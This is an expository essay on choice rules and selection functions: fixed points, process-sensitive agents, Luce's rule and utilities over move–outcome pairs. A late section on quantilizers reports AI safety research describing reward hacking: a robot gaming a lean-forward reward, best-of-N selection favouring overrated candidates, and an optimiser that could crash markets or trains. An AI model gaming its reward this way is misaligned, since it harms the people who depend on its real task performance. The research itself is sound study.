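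| Tarski | X is a complete lattice, an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, and p: X → X preserves the order | At least one fixed point, including a smallest and a largest |

In the numerical example, p is continuous and maps the interval from 0 to 100 into itself, so Brouwer's theorem applies. Tarski's theorem also applies, because a higher guess gives a higher target. Banach's theorem gives the most information. Changing the guess by 9 changes the target by 2, so p multiplies distances by 2/9 and therefore has exactly one fixed point.

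Banach's theorem also gives a way to find the fixed point without solving the equation. One can start with any guess, work out its target, and use that as the next guess. Starting from 50 gives 33.33, 29.63, 28.81 and 28.62, and each step removes seven ninths of the remaining error.

*Mean-Field Learning* (2012) uses the same kind of repetition to describe a population whose members respond to the previous average guess. It adds a constant μ to the target, so the response to an average of m is μ + am, where a is the fraction. The responses approach μ/(1 − a) if a is below 1 and this number is within the permitted range. With μ = 10 and a = 2/3, they approach 30 instead of 0.

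For two candidates, Brouwer's theorem does not apply because there is nothing between A and B. Banach's theorem covers only the constant contexts, because a context can bring two candidates closer together only by sending both to the same one. Tarski's theorem also covers the identity, since the identity and the constant contexts all preserve the order if we place A below B. The swap reverses that order, but majority rule never produces the swap, because changing a vote from A to B can't change the winner from B to A, so a judge who wants to back the winner always can.

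Hedges and colleagues nevertheless remark that most functions from a set to itself have no fixed point. For finite sets, the opposite is true. On a set of n elements, a function without a fixed point can send each element to any of the n − 1 others, so there are (n − 1)ⁿ such functions out of nⁿ. Their share is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

The share of functions with no fixed point is 25% on a set of two elements, 30% on three and 35% on ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as the set grows. So at least 63% of functions on any finite set have a fixed point. On an infinite set, "most" has no clear meaning until someone specifies how to weight the functions. Which contexts arise in practice depends on the situation, and in the three-judge vote all of them have a fixed point.

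### Choosing when there is no fixed point

A fixed point can disappear because of a small change in the permitted moves. Suppose the players in the number game may name only whole numbers, while the target can still be a fraction. If the other two numbers sum to S, the guess that equals its own target is 2S/7, which is a whole number only when S is a multiple of 7. For other sums, the player's choice depends on the default:

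| Sum of the other two numbers | Exact solution | Default: accept everything | Default: accept nothing | Default: accept the nearest miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 99 | 28.29 | 0 to 100 | None | 28 |
| 100 | 28.57 | 0 to 100 | None | 29 |
| 105 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

When no move is a fixed point, Hedges and colleagues usually accept every move, on the grounds that an agent who cannot succeed is equally happy, or unhappy, with all of them. This suits a judge who faces the swap, but makes little sense when players name numbers. When the sum of the other players' numbers rises from 98 to 99, a player who would accept only 28 becomes willing to name 100, which would miss the target by almost 56.

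If the agent accepts nothing, it has clearly failed, but that doesn't determine what it will do next. The player still has to name a number. If the player could leave the game instead, leaving would be another move, and the model would have to include an outcome for it.

The third default accepts the moves for which the distance between x and p(x) is smallest. With a sum of 100, a guess of 29 misses its target by 0.33 and a guess of 28 misses by 0.44, so the player names 29. Under this default, the player's choice changes gradually as the sum changes. The default also restores part of the role that closeness plays in Keynes's competition, although Keynes compares different readers' entries rather than one player's possible guesses. Because it minimises a number calculated from both the move and its outcome, it is close to ordinary maximisation.

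Finding the nearest miss requires a way to measure distance. If we can tell only whether two candidates are the same or different, all misses are equally large, and the default again accepts everything. With infinitely many moves, there may also be no nearest miss. For example, if p(x) = x + e⁻ˣ on the real numbers, each guess x misses by e⁻ˣ, so a larger guess always comes closer. A nearest miss always exists if p is continuous on a closed and bounded interval.

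When the judge chooses a number and no fixed point exists, the best default therefore seems to be the number that comes closest to being one. When the judge chooses a candidate, it is reasonable to treat every candidate as acceptable, but the modeller should say so, because "wants to back the winner" doesn't specify what the judge does when backing the winner is impossible.

### The economist's work inside the model

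Hedges and colleagues call agents who follow the fixed-point rule "reflexive" because these agents solve a problem inside the model that the economist would otherwise have to solve outside it. An economist who models the judge with payoffs of 1 and 0, for example, has to solve the judge's problem first.

Hedges and colleagues connect this idea to the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one economic policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when they expect the policy to change. Many economists responded by giving the people in their models *rational expectations*, meaning forecasts that agree with the model's predictions. Hedges and colleagues quote Thomas Sargent, who described the idea as requiring that the agents in a model be able to forecast and optimise as well as the economist who built it.

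Rational expectations are mathematically similar to the judge's rule because both involve a fixed point. People's expectations affect what they do, which affects what happens, so a model defines a function from expectations to results. Rational expectations are a fixed point of that function. But this fixed point concerns the expectations of everyone in the economy, whereas the judge looks for a fixed point of a function from a single vote to a winner. The judge also doesn't forecast anything, because the other votes are already part of p.

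It is also not clear that the fixed-point rule makes an agent more reflexive than maximisation does. An agent who follows argmax also receives the whole of p and works out which moves are acceptable. The difference that Hedges and colleagues describe arises because their economist replaces the winners with payoffs of 1 and 0 before the judge chooses. The economist could do the same for a judge who wanted to elect A, and that judge would also only have to choose between 1 and 0.

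The comparison with Lucas is more convincing as an argument about what stays the same when the rules change. If the rules change so that the contestant with fewer votes wins, the economist has to recalculate the payoff table, but the judge still follows the fixed-point rule. Lucas similarly wanted economists to base their predictions on features of people that a new policy would not change. However, a utility of 1 whenever the vote matches the winner would also stay the same under the new voting rule, so this advantage comes from stating the judge's aim in general terms.

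## Rules that count routes, restrict actions or depend on a default

The fixed-point rule works only when moves and outcomes come from the same set, so that a vote for A can match a win for A. Usually they come from different sets, as when the moves are roads and the outcomes are destinations. An agent can still care how an outcome comes about, perhaps because several roads lead to it or because the only way to get it is illegal.

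### Counting the moves that lead to an outcome

Hedges and colleagues call an agent "safe" if it accepts the outcome that the most moves lead to. In their example, the agent likes three beaches equally. Its moves are six highways, of which one leads to the first beach, two to the second and three to the third, so it goes to the third.

Their reason is that the driver wants to avoid the risk of a traffic jam, but this works only if the driver can switch roads. Suppose each highway has a one in ten chance of being blocked, independently of the others. A driver who hears the traffic news before picking a highway will find all roads to the first beach blocked one time in ten, and all roads to the third blocked one time in a thousand. A driver who must commit to one highway in advance gets stuck one time in ten, whichever beach it leads to. In the model, a move is a single highway, so the number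 of highways represents an ability to switch that p leaves out.

An averaging agent also uses the number of moves, but in a different way. It computes the average outcome over all moves,

A = (sum of p(x) over all x in X) / |X|,

and accepts the reachable outcomes closest to A. Hedges and colleagues also give a version that averages over the distinct outcomes in Im(p), so that each outcome enters the sum once however many moves lead to it. Three moves and two outcomes are enough to compare the rules:

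| Outcomes of the three moves | Most reachable outcome | Average over moves | Closest outcome | Average over distinct outcomes | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 and 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 and 1 |

Both contexts have the image {0, 1}. The safe agent and the agent who averages over moves give different answers in the two contexts, so their quantifiers are context-dependent. The average over distinct outcomes depends only on the image, so it produces the same tie in both contexts. A diner who orders the wine closest to the average price on the menu could be following either averaging rule, depending on whether the diner counts three bottles at 20 euros three times or once.

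When only two outcomes are reachable, the safe agent and the agent who averages over moves always agree, because the average lies closer to the outcome with more moves. With three outcomes they can disagree. If four moves yield 0, 0, 4 and 5, the safe agent accepts 0, but the averaging agent accepts 4, the outcome closest to the average of 2.25.

Renaming the moves affects neither rule, but splitting a move in two can change what the counting rule selects. If the modeller treats each lane of a highway as a separate move, and the only highway to the first beach has four lanes while all the others have one, the safe agent now prefers the first beach, even though the roads are the same. A maximiser's accepted outcomes never depend on how the modeller divides the moves, because a second copy of a move adds nothing to the image. Anyone who models an agent with a counting rule therefore has to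 explain why they chose that division of moves over a finer or coarser one.

### Maximising over permitted moves

Some agents rule out certain moves before they compare outcomes. Hedges and colleagues describe an honest agent who wants as much money as possible but will not break the law. The agent discards the unlawful moves, finds the largest payoff among the rest, and accepts that payoff. The late riser follows the same kind of rule, but discards the morning flight.

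The idea comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who quotes Adam Smith's remark that people often follow general rules about which sorts of action to avoid. Sen suggests modelling such people as first restricting themselves to permissible actions and then maximising. The order matters because an agent that maximised first and then discarded unlawful moves would have no move left whenever the most lucrative one was unlawful.

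Hedges and colleagues also describe an agent with a price. If the best unlawful reward is above a threshold T, this agent maximises over all moves, and otherwise it behaves like the honest agent. Suppose that T is 100 and that the agent can take a job, work freelance or commit fraud:

| Context | Job | Freelance | Fraud | Honest agent accepts | Threshold agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
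| 2 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | 120 | 50 | 120 |
| 4 | 120 | 30 | 50 | 120 | 120 |

Contexts 1 and 2 have the same image, and both agents accept 50 in one and 80 in the other. Contexts 3 and 4 also share an image, but only the honest agent's answer changes between them.

The threshold agent accepts the largest reachable reward whenever that reward exceeds T. If an unlawful move yields it, the best unlawful reward is above T, so the agent maximises over all reachable rewards. If only lawful moves yield it, the honest agent would accept it too. How a reward is reached therefore affects which rewards this agent accepts only when every reachable reward is at most T.

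Hedges and colleagues describe the agent as giving in when the gain is high enough, but their formula uses the whole reward from crime, not the difference between crime and honest work. The agent therefore commits fraud for one extra euro if the job pays 119 and fraud pays 120, but stays honest if lawful work pays nothing and fraud pays 100. A rule based on the difference would be more plausible. Suppose the agent breaks the law only for at least 100 more than the best lawful reward. With 150 from the job, 30 from freelance work and 200 from fraud, it accepts 150. If the job and fraud exchange payoffs, it accepts 200. Under this rule, process can matter however large the rewards are. Experiments on lying offer evidence on which rule is closer to how people behave.

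Both agents also have a problem with ties. Suppose the job and fraud each pay 50. The honest agent's quantifier accepts 50, and translating this outcome back into moves makes fraud acceptable too. Hedges and colleagues define the agent by this quantifier, so their definition describes someone who wants exactly what honest work would pay but doesn't mind earning it dishonestly. Describing an honest person requires the selection function that accepts a move x only if x is lawful and no other lawful move pays more. This function accepts the job and rejects fraud even though both pay 50, so it is not closed. Honesty is therefore process-sensitive in both senses, whereas the most-reachable-outcome rule is closed.

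If every available move is unlawful, the honest agent finds none acceptable. One remedy is a lexicographic ranking that places every lawful move above every unlawful one and uses money only to compare moves of the same legal status. An agent with this ranking behaves like the honest agent whenever a lawful move exists and otherwise chooses the unlawful move that pays the most. Because the ranking is over moves together with their payoffs, a utility over money alone cannot reproduce it.

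### Comparing outcomes with a default

A default can affect a choice even when the agent doesn't take it. Consider someone who will accept any job that pays at least as much as the current one. Let x₀ be the move of staying put. The agent looks up p(x₀), compares every other outcome with it, and accepts

{x ∈ X : p(x) ≥ p(x₀)}.

Suppose three jobs pay 30, 50 and 80. The agent accepts 50 and 80 if the current job pays 50, but only 80 if the current job pays 80. The image is {30, 50, 80} in both cases, so the rule is context-dependent. It is also closed, and it is total because the agent always accepts the default.

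This is one way to formalise *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Formalisations differ in whether the process of choosing matters. If "good enough" means a fixed salary of at least 60, the set of available salaries determines which ones are acceptable, so the rule is context-independent, though sometimes no salary qualifies. If the agent considers the jobs in a fixed order and takes the first that pays at least 60, the rule is context-dependent even though the standard never changes. When the first job pays 70 and the second pays 80, the agent accepts 70, but it would accept 80 if the two salaries were swapped.

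Hedges and colleagues illustrate satisficing with the ideal-move agent, such as a traveller who accepts any fare within 20 euros of the noon flight's. In their formula, outcomes are points in n-dimensional space, and the agent accepts every point within a distance r of p(x₀), where x₀ is now the ideal move. This agent is context-dependent, because finding the acceptable region requires knowing where x₀ leads, but they list it among their context-independent examples. If the noon flight costs 90 euros and the other two cost 150, the traveller accepts fares from 70 to 110. If the noon flight costs 150 and the others cost 90, the traveller accepts fares from 130 to 170. The image is {90, 150} in both cases, but the acceptable fare on offer changes from 90 to 150.

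Unlike the job-seeker, the ideal-move agent rejects outcomes much better than the reference point as well as those much worse. If the noon fare is 90 euros, the traveller would turn down a fare of 40. Rejecting a much lower price is odd, but the rule is reasonable for a location or a room temperature, where being too far from the ideal in any direction is bad.

The selection function that always returns {x₀} ignores the context p, but it is context-dependent by definition because its accepted outcome, p(x₀), can change while the image of p stays the same. Context-dependence means that the image alone does not always determine which outcomes an agent will accept, whether or not the agent studies the context.

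### Luce's rule and the second bus

The rules so far sort moves into acceptable and unacceptable. A probabilistic rule instead takes p and returns a probability for each move. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the moves that lead to it. We again test for context-dependence by looking for two contexts with the same image, this time ones in which some outcome has different probabilities.

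In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule that gives each option s a positive weight v(s). The probability of choosing s is its share of the total weight:

v(s) / (sum of v(t) over all available options t).

*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) sets out the axiom behind this formula. For any smaller set B of the available options that includes s, the probability of choosing s from the full set must equal the probability that the choice falls in B, multiplied by the probability of choosing s when only B is available. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on what else is available. Luce regarded his axiom as a probabilistic form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

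Suppose a traveller can take a train or a bus and gives each vehicle equal weight, so each has probability 1/2. If the bus company adds a second bus, identical except for its colour, each of the three vehicles has probability 1/3, and the probability of going by bus rises to 2/3. If there are instead two trains and one bus, the traveller still has three moves and the possible outcomes are still train and bus, but the probability of going by bus is 1/3.

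Gérard Debreu objected to this feature in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and later writers illustrate his objection with buses. Blavatskyy (2023), in *Debreu's choice model*, describes someone choosing between a car and a blue bus. Adding a red bus that is otherwise identical to the blue one should leave the probability of taking the car unchanged and halve that of taking the blue bus. If the car and the blue bus each started at 1/2, the car should stay at 1/2 and each bus should have 1/4, but Luce's rule gives each of the three options 1/3.

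Luce's rule is almost the reverse of the rule of ordering the second most expensive wine. The wine rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives but uses only the set of prices. Luce's rule satisfies a version of that condition, since the odds between the train and the first bus stay at 1:1 when a second bus is added. But because it keeps those odds fixed for each vehicle separately, the probability of going by bus depends on the number of buses.

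One way to meet the objection is to apply Luce's formula to attributes of the options. In *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) propose an "attribute rule" in which the agent first chooses an attribute with probability proportional to its weight, then chooses among the options that have it. Suppose "bus" has weight 3 and "train" has weight 2. With one bus and one train, the bus has probability 3/5. With three buses, the attribute "bus" still has probability 3/5, which the buses share equally, so each has 1/5 and the train keeps 2/5. If Luce's rule applied these weights to the vehicles instead, adding the two buses would lower the train's probability from 2/5 to 2/11.

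If each outcome is exactly one attribute, the attribute rule is context-independent, because the outcome probabilities depend only on which attributes are present. But Gul and colleagues point out that what counts as an attribute depends on the person choosing. For example, a traveller who cares about colour doesn't treat a red bus as a copy of a yellow one.

Options can also overlap without being copies. In another of their examples, airline r flies to two destinations, s flies only to the first and t only to the second. A traveller who gives the destinations equal weight and doesn't care about airlines chooses r over s with probability 3/4, because r gets all of the second destination's weight and half of the first's. When t is added, r gets only half of each destination's weight, so its probability falls to 1/2, whereas Luce's rule would predict 3/5.

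Luce's rule is context-dependent by the definition based on images. Gul and colleagues call the independence condition that characterises the rule a requirement of context-independence, but they use that term for comparisons in which the competing options change.

### Quantilizers

Debreu treated sensitivity to the number of options as a defect, but Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule called a *quantilizer* that uses a similar sensitivity as a safeguard. It starts from a base distribution γ, which gives each move a probability, such as how likely a person would be to make it. It ranks the moves by expected utility, keeps the top moves that together hold a fraction q of the probability in γ, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to γ.

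Suppose there are ten equally likely moves and q is one fifth, so the rule chooses between the top two moves with equal probability. If one move yields 10 and the others yield 0, the outcome 10 has probability 1/2. If five moves yield 10 and the other five yield 0, the outcome 10 has probability 1. The image is {0, 10} in both contexts, and a maximiser would obtain 10 in both.

Taylor proposed the rule to limit how hard an AI system optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose utility function leaves out the harm of a market crash. If crashing the market is the most profitable move, a maximiser will choose it. A quantilizer can also choose it, but only with limited probability. It never gives a move more than 1/q times its probability under γ, because at most it divides γ(x) by q. If c(x)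 is any cost that is never negative, then

expected cost under the quantilizer = sum of Q(x)c(x) ≤ sum of (γ(x)/q)c(x) = (1/q) × expected cost under γ,

where Q(x) is the probability that the quantilizer picks x. If ordinary traders would make the disastrous trade one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes it at most one time in a hundred. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is, only that ordinary moves seldom incur it.

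The base distribution thus stands in for whatever the utility function omits. It also makes the rule depend on which moves lead to an outcome, not only on how many do. If the single move that yields 10 had a base probability of 1% instead of 10%, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would choose it 5% of the time instead of 50%.

MIRI acknowledged that the rule depends heavily on the choice of γ and behaves poorly in repeated games. It also behaves poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

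Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when quantilization helps. He divided the designer's true aim into an explicit reward, which the system receives, and an implicit reward, which it does not. If the implicit reward can only lower the score, so that the explicit reward overestimates performance, quantilizers have the best guaranteed performance. If the explicit reward can underestimate performance by any amount but overestimate it only up to a fixed limit, the best guarantee comes either from maximising the explicit reward or from imitating the human demonstrations.

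Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In one, the explicit reward for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, while the true score depended on staying up and moving ahead. A system trained to maximise the explicit reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers had better true scores than the maximiser in all three tasks. In the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, which were driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The results therefore support limiting optimisation more clearly than they support choosing quantilizers over copying people.

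*Quantilization*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a closely related method, best-of-N sampling, is already in use. It draws N candidates from a base distribution and takes the one with the highest score. Each move has only N chances to appear, so it can be at most N times as likely as under the base distribution, and the cost bound holds with N in place of 1/q. The rule is also context-dependent. With the same ten moves and N = 5, the outcome 10 has a probability of about 41% if one move yields it and 97% if five do.

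The bound weakens as N grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, larger values of N increasingly favoured candidates whose scores were too optimistic. With N = 75, choosing at random with a bias towards high scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring candidate, helped only modestly. No single strength of bias was best for both completing tasks and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

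*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to limit optimisation. In its simplest model, there are finitely many states of the world, people value some more than others, and no state is perfect. An agent whose values differ from people's about just one state can bring about the worst outcome if it optimises without limit. In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains collide. The agent agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1.

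Cross and colleagues mention that their results favour quantilizers, but they don't analyse how one would behave. In the railway example, that depends almost entirely on the base distribution. If human operators choose the colliding setting once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it once in 100 times. If the base distribution gives all four settings equal probability, the colliding setting takes up the whole top hundredth, so the same quantilizer crashes the trains every time.

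## Whether process can be written into the outcomes

An economist can answer every example so far by describing the outcomes more fully. If a judge cares about having voted for the winner, then "A won and I voted for A" is a different outcome from "A won and I voted for B". If a traveller hates early mornings, a 90-euro flight at dawn is a different outcome from a 90-euro flight at noon. On this view, agents seem to care about process only because we have described the outcomes too thinly.

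Adding the move to the outcome removes process-sensitivity, in the sense used here, from any rule, but it turns only some of those rules into maximisation. We can convert more of them by adding more to the outcome. If we add the whole context, we can convert every total rule, but then we learn almost nothing about an agent by calling it a maximiser.

### Adding the move to the outcome

Replace each outcome p(x) with the move–outcome pair (x, p(x)). This gives a new context,

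p⁺: X → X × R, with p⁺(x) = (x, p(x)).

The image of p⁺ is the set of all these pairs, which mathematicians call the graph of p. On the original price list, the image of p is {90, 120}. The image of p⁺ is {(morning, 120), (noon, 90), (evening, 90)}, and anyone who has it can look up the fare of each flight. A rule that needed all of p can therefore work from the image of p⁺ alone.

For any selection function ε, we can define a rule for the new outcomes that accepts the pair (x, p(x)) exactly when ε accepts x in the context p. The new rule is context-independent, because two contexts of the form x ↦ (x, p(x)) are the same whenever they have the same image. It is also closed, because no two moves lead to the same pair. Both properties hold for every ε, since the construction removes every case in which either could fail, so we can't use them to learn anything about ε.

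It also doesn't follow that the agent maximises anything. The diner who orders the second most expensive wine follows a rule that is context-independent and closed, but no ranking of prices reproduces the diner's choices. Likewise, a rule that depends only on the graph of p can pick from that graph in any way. The agent maximises only if it picks the best pairs according to a ranking that stays the same across contexts.

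### Which rules a ranking of pairs can represent

A utility on outcomes assigns a number v(r) to each outcome r, and the agent accepts the moves x for which v(p(x)) is largest. For the thrifty traveller, v(r) = −r. A utility on pairs assigns a number u(x, r) to each move x together with its outcome r, and the agent accepts the moves for which u(x, p(x)) is largest. The number u(x, r) must be the same in every context in which x leads to r.

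No utility on outcomes can represent the fixed-point rule, but a utility on pairs can:

u(x, r) = 1 if x = r, and 0 otherwise.

If no vote matches its winner, every vote scores 0 and ties for best, so maximizing this utility means accepting everything when there is no fixed point. In the number game, maximizing u(x, r) = −|x − r| gives the nearest miss instead. No utility can produce the convention of accepting nothing, because at least one of finitely many moves always has the highest score.

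The honest agent, in the sense of someone who rejects fraud even when it pays exactly as much as the job, also has a utility on pairs. If all payoffs lie between zero and a million euros, adding two million to each lawful payoff ranks every lawful move above every unlawful one.

For the threshold agent, who will break the law when crime pays more than T, we change every unlawful payoff of T or less to −1 and leave the other payoffs as they are. If some crime pays more than T, the highest payoff overall is also above T, so none of the moves we changed could have been the best. If no crime pays more than T, every unlawful move scores −1 and the agent takes the best lawful one. An agent who wants at least 100 euros extra for breaking the law is simpler to represent, because we just subtract 100 from each unlawful payoff.

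The driver who picks the beach with the most roads is different. Suppose there are three roads and two beaches, a and b, and write (a, a, b) for the context in which roads 1 and 2 lead to a and road 3 leads to b. In this context the driver accepts road 1 and rejects road 3, so

u(1, a) > u(3, b).

Now let road 2 lead to b instead. In the context (a, b, b), the driver accepts road 3 and rejects road 1, so

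u(3, b) > u(1, a).

No utility on pairs can satisfy both. Road 1 leads to a and road 3 leads to b in both contexts, so the utility of each pair must stay the same. But the driver's choice between these two roads reverses when road 2's destination changes. If we set a = 0 and b = 1, the same two contexts also rule out a utility on pairs for the agent who averages over moves.

A similar argument applies to the worker who accepts any job that pays at least as much as the current one. Suppose the current job pays 30, job 1 pays 50 and job 2 pays 80. The worker accepts all three, which requires u(job 1, 50) = u(job 2, 80). If the current job paid 60, the worker would still accept job 2 but reject job 1, which requires u(job 2, 80) > u(job 1, 50).

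The wine rule also fails, even if each outcome includes the bottle's name as well as its price, although the rule isn't process-sensitive. If three bottles cost 20, 30 and 40 euros, the diner accepts the second bottle and rejects the first. If the third bottle's price falls to 30, the second-highest price is 20, so the diner accepts the first bottle and rejects the second.

Hedges and colleagues' own definition of the honest agent, which makes fraud acceptable when it pays the same as the best lawful move, cannot be represented by a utility on pairs either. If the job and fraud pay 80 and freelance work pays 50, this agent accepts fraud and rejects freelance work. If the job's pay falls to 50, the agent accepts freelance work and rejects fraud, though freelance work still pays 50 and fraud still pays 80.

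| Rule | Process-sensitive? | Does a ranking of outcomes represent it? | Does a ranking of pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fare | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed point, or everything if there is none | Yes | No | Yes |
| Best lawful payoff, never fraud | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most reachable outcome | Yes | No | No |
| At least as good as the default | Yes | No | No |
| Second-highest price | No | No | No |

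Whether an agent cares about process is separate from whether it maximises. The judge who backs the winner cares about process and is an ordinary maximiser once we describe the outcomes properly. The diner doesn't care which bottle has which price, and including the bottle in the outcome still doesn't make the diner's rule a form of maximisation.

### Chains of comparisons

In each of these failures, the agent accepts one pair and rejects another, but in a different context accepts the rejected pair although the first is still available. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that any total rule that avoids this must be a maximiser if the agent could face every finite set of options. That condition fails here, because a context gives the agent a menu with exactly one pair for each move. The pairs (1, a) and (1, b) are never on the same menu, because road 1 cannot lead to both beaches at once.

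With so few menus, a rule can avoid every direct reversal and still have no ranking behind it. Imagine a driver who takes the left road if both roads lead to the same place and the right road if they lead to different places:

| Left road leads to | Right road leads to | Driver takes | What a ranking would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | Left | (left, a) above (right, a) |
| b | a | Right | (right, a) above (left, b) |
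| b | b | Left | (left, b) above (right, b) |
| a | b | Right | (right, b) above (left, a) |

No two pairs appear together in more than one row, so the driver can never reverse a comparison. But the last column forms a cycle that starts and ends at (left, a).

Marcel Richter's *Revealed Preference Theory* (1966) gives the condition that excludes such circles, called *congruence*. Say that s is revealed to be at least as good as t if the agent accepts s from a menu that also contains t, or if a chain of such comparisons leads from s to t. Congruence requires that if s is revealed to be at least as good as t, and the agent accepts t from a menu that contains s, then the agent also accepts s from that menu. The driver violates congruence because a chain runs from (left, a) down to (right, b), but the driver accepts only (right, b) when both are available.

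For total rules, congruence holds exactly when some complete and transitive ranking represents the rule, whatever the menus are. A rule that maximises such a ranking satisfies congruence because no step down a chain of revealed comparisons can lead to a better pair. For the converse, the revealed comparisons may leave some pairs unranked against each other, but they can always be extended to a complete and transitive ranking that preserves every strict comparison. An accepted pair is then at least as good as everything else on its menu. If the agent accepts t from a menu and rejects s, the choice reveals t to be at least as good as s. The reverse can't hold, since congruence would then have made s acceptable, so t ranks strictly above s and s is not among the best pairs on the menu.

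A ranking of finitely many pairs always gives a utility, because we can number its levels. A ranking of infinitely many pairs may not. For example, an agent might take the higher payoff and break ties in favour of move a over move b, where a payoff can be any real number. For each payoff r, u(a, r) must exceed u(b, r), and the intervals between u(b, r) and u(a, r) for different payoffs cannot overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such utility exists, even though the ranking is clear. If payoffs come in whole cents, subtracting a tenth of a cent from every payoff from b gives a utility that matches the ranking.

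### Adding the whole context

An economist who is determined to call the route-counting driver a maximiser can go further and let the outcome of a move be the move together with the entire context, (x, p). Then

u(x, p) = 1 if x ∈ ε(p), and 0 otherwise

represents any total selection function ε, including the driver who alternates between left and right. It succeeds because no outcome ever appears on two menus. The agent's choices in one context therefore have no bearing on its choices in another, and no sequence of choices could contradict the claim that the agent maximises u. The claim excludes only agents who sometimes accept nothing.

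Descriptions in between are more useful. For the route-counting driver, an outcome need only record the beach and the number of roads that lead there, and the utility is that number. For the worker, an outcome need only record the new salary and the current one, and the utility is 1 if the new salary is at least as high and 0 otherwise. These descriptions still allow predictions. If two maps have the same number of roads to each beach, the driver must go to the same beach on both.

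Hedges and colleagues object that an economist has to recalculate payoffs for each new game. This isn't so for the judge who wants to vote for the winner, since the payoff "1 if my vote equals the winner" applies under every voting rule. Hedges and colleagues also object that redefining the outcomes changes the outcome function for every player, but the other judges' utilities need not depend on the extra information.

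The complaint about recalculation is stronger for the rules that no ranking of pairs represents. Any table of payoffs for roads and beaches that suits the context (a, a, b) gives the wrong answer in (a, b, b), so the economist has to redo it. There is a general formula here too, the number of moves that share x's outcome, but evaluating it requires the whole of p, not just x and p(x). A utility that takes the context as an input is a higher-order function, which is what Hedges and colleagues wanted economists to use.

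### Sen on the act of choosing

Amartya Sen, whose work suggested the honest agent, accepts that outcomes can include process but thinks that this may still leave something out. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) distinguishes *culmination outcomes*, which describe only how things end up, from *comprehensive outcomes*, which also describe how the choice came about. In one of his examples, a garden party has one especially comfortable chair. A guest may be delighted to sit there if the host insists, but may refuse to rush for the chair when free to choose. Sitting in the chair is the same culmination outcome either way. The guest's preferences are *chooser-dependent* because they depend on who chooses.

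A move–outcome pair is a simple comprehensive outcome because it includes both the result and what the agent did to bring it about. Sen argues that maximising behaviour, suitably formulated, can take account of the process of choice, although choices then lack some of the regularities that economists usually expect.

The guest's reluctance to grab the chair is a self-imposed constraint. Sen describes two ways to model it. The first has the guest maximise over the permissible moves only, like the honest agent. The second builds the constraint into the ranking, so that the guest behaves as if grabbing the best chair were worse than taking an ordinary one. Hedges and colleagues point out that both methods lead to the same actions in Sen's examples.

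They don't always agree if the ranking covers only pairs. When the set of permissible moves is fixed, as it is for the honest agent, we can rank every permissible pair above every other pair. But what is permissible may depend on the context. In an earlier paper, Sen describes a guest who wants as large a slice of cake as possible without taking the largest. If no two slices are the same size, the guest takes the second largest, as in the wine rule. No ranking of slices together with their sizes can represent this rule.

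The guest's choices look as inconsistent as the diner's until we know the guest's manners, which explain them. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

Even where an "as if" ranking exists, Sen doubts that it describes a preference. He writes that a moral constraint can lead a person to an outcome that the person does not desire in any sense, and that explaining such conduct "calls for something more than the establishment of formal equivalences". The difference can matter in practice. If we inferred from the garden-party guest's choices that the guest disliked the comfortable chair, we would advise the host to offer it to someone else.

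Hedges and colleagues add two objections of their own. First, they object that an "as if" ranking has to be rewritten whenever social norms change. But their own rule for the honest agent lists the lawful moves, so it would also have to be rewritten if the law changed. Second, they object that merely discarding forbidden moves cannot represent an agent who breaks the law when the reward is high enough. That is correct, but a ranking of pairs can represent such an agent.

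### Rankings with gaps

Sen's second reason for paying attention to the act of choosing is that people may have to choose before they have finished comparing their options, which leaves gaps in their ranking. As Hedges and colleagues report, Sen holds that maximisation doesn't require a complete ranking, only that the agent choose an option not known to be worse than another available one.

This weaker idea of maximisation covers more rules, including that of the worker who compares jobs with the current one. Suppose the pair (current job, d) beats (new job, r) whenever the salary r is less than the salary d, and no other pair beats anything. Two new jobs are then never comparable, however much their salaries differ. The worker accepts every job that nothing beats, meaning every job that pays at least as much as the current one. So the rule maximises an incomplete ranking of pairs, though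 it can't maximise a complete one.

The route-counting driver still doesn't fit. In the context (a, a, b), the driver accepts road 1, so (3, b) does not beat (1, a). In (a, b, a), the driver also accepts road 1, so (2, b) does not beat (1, a). But in (a, b, b) the driver rejects road 1, even though (2, b) and (3, b) are the only pairs that could have beaten (1, a). Unlike the worker, who rejects a job because of one particular alternative, the driver rejects a road because of several others taken together.

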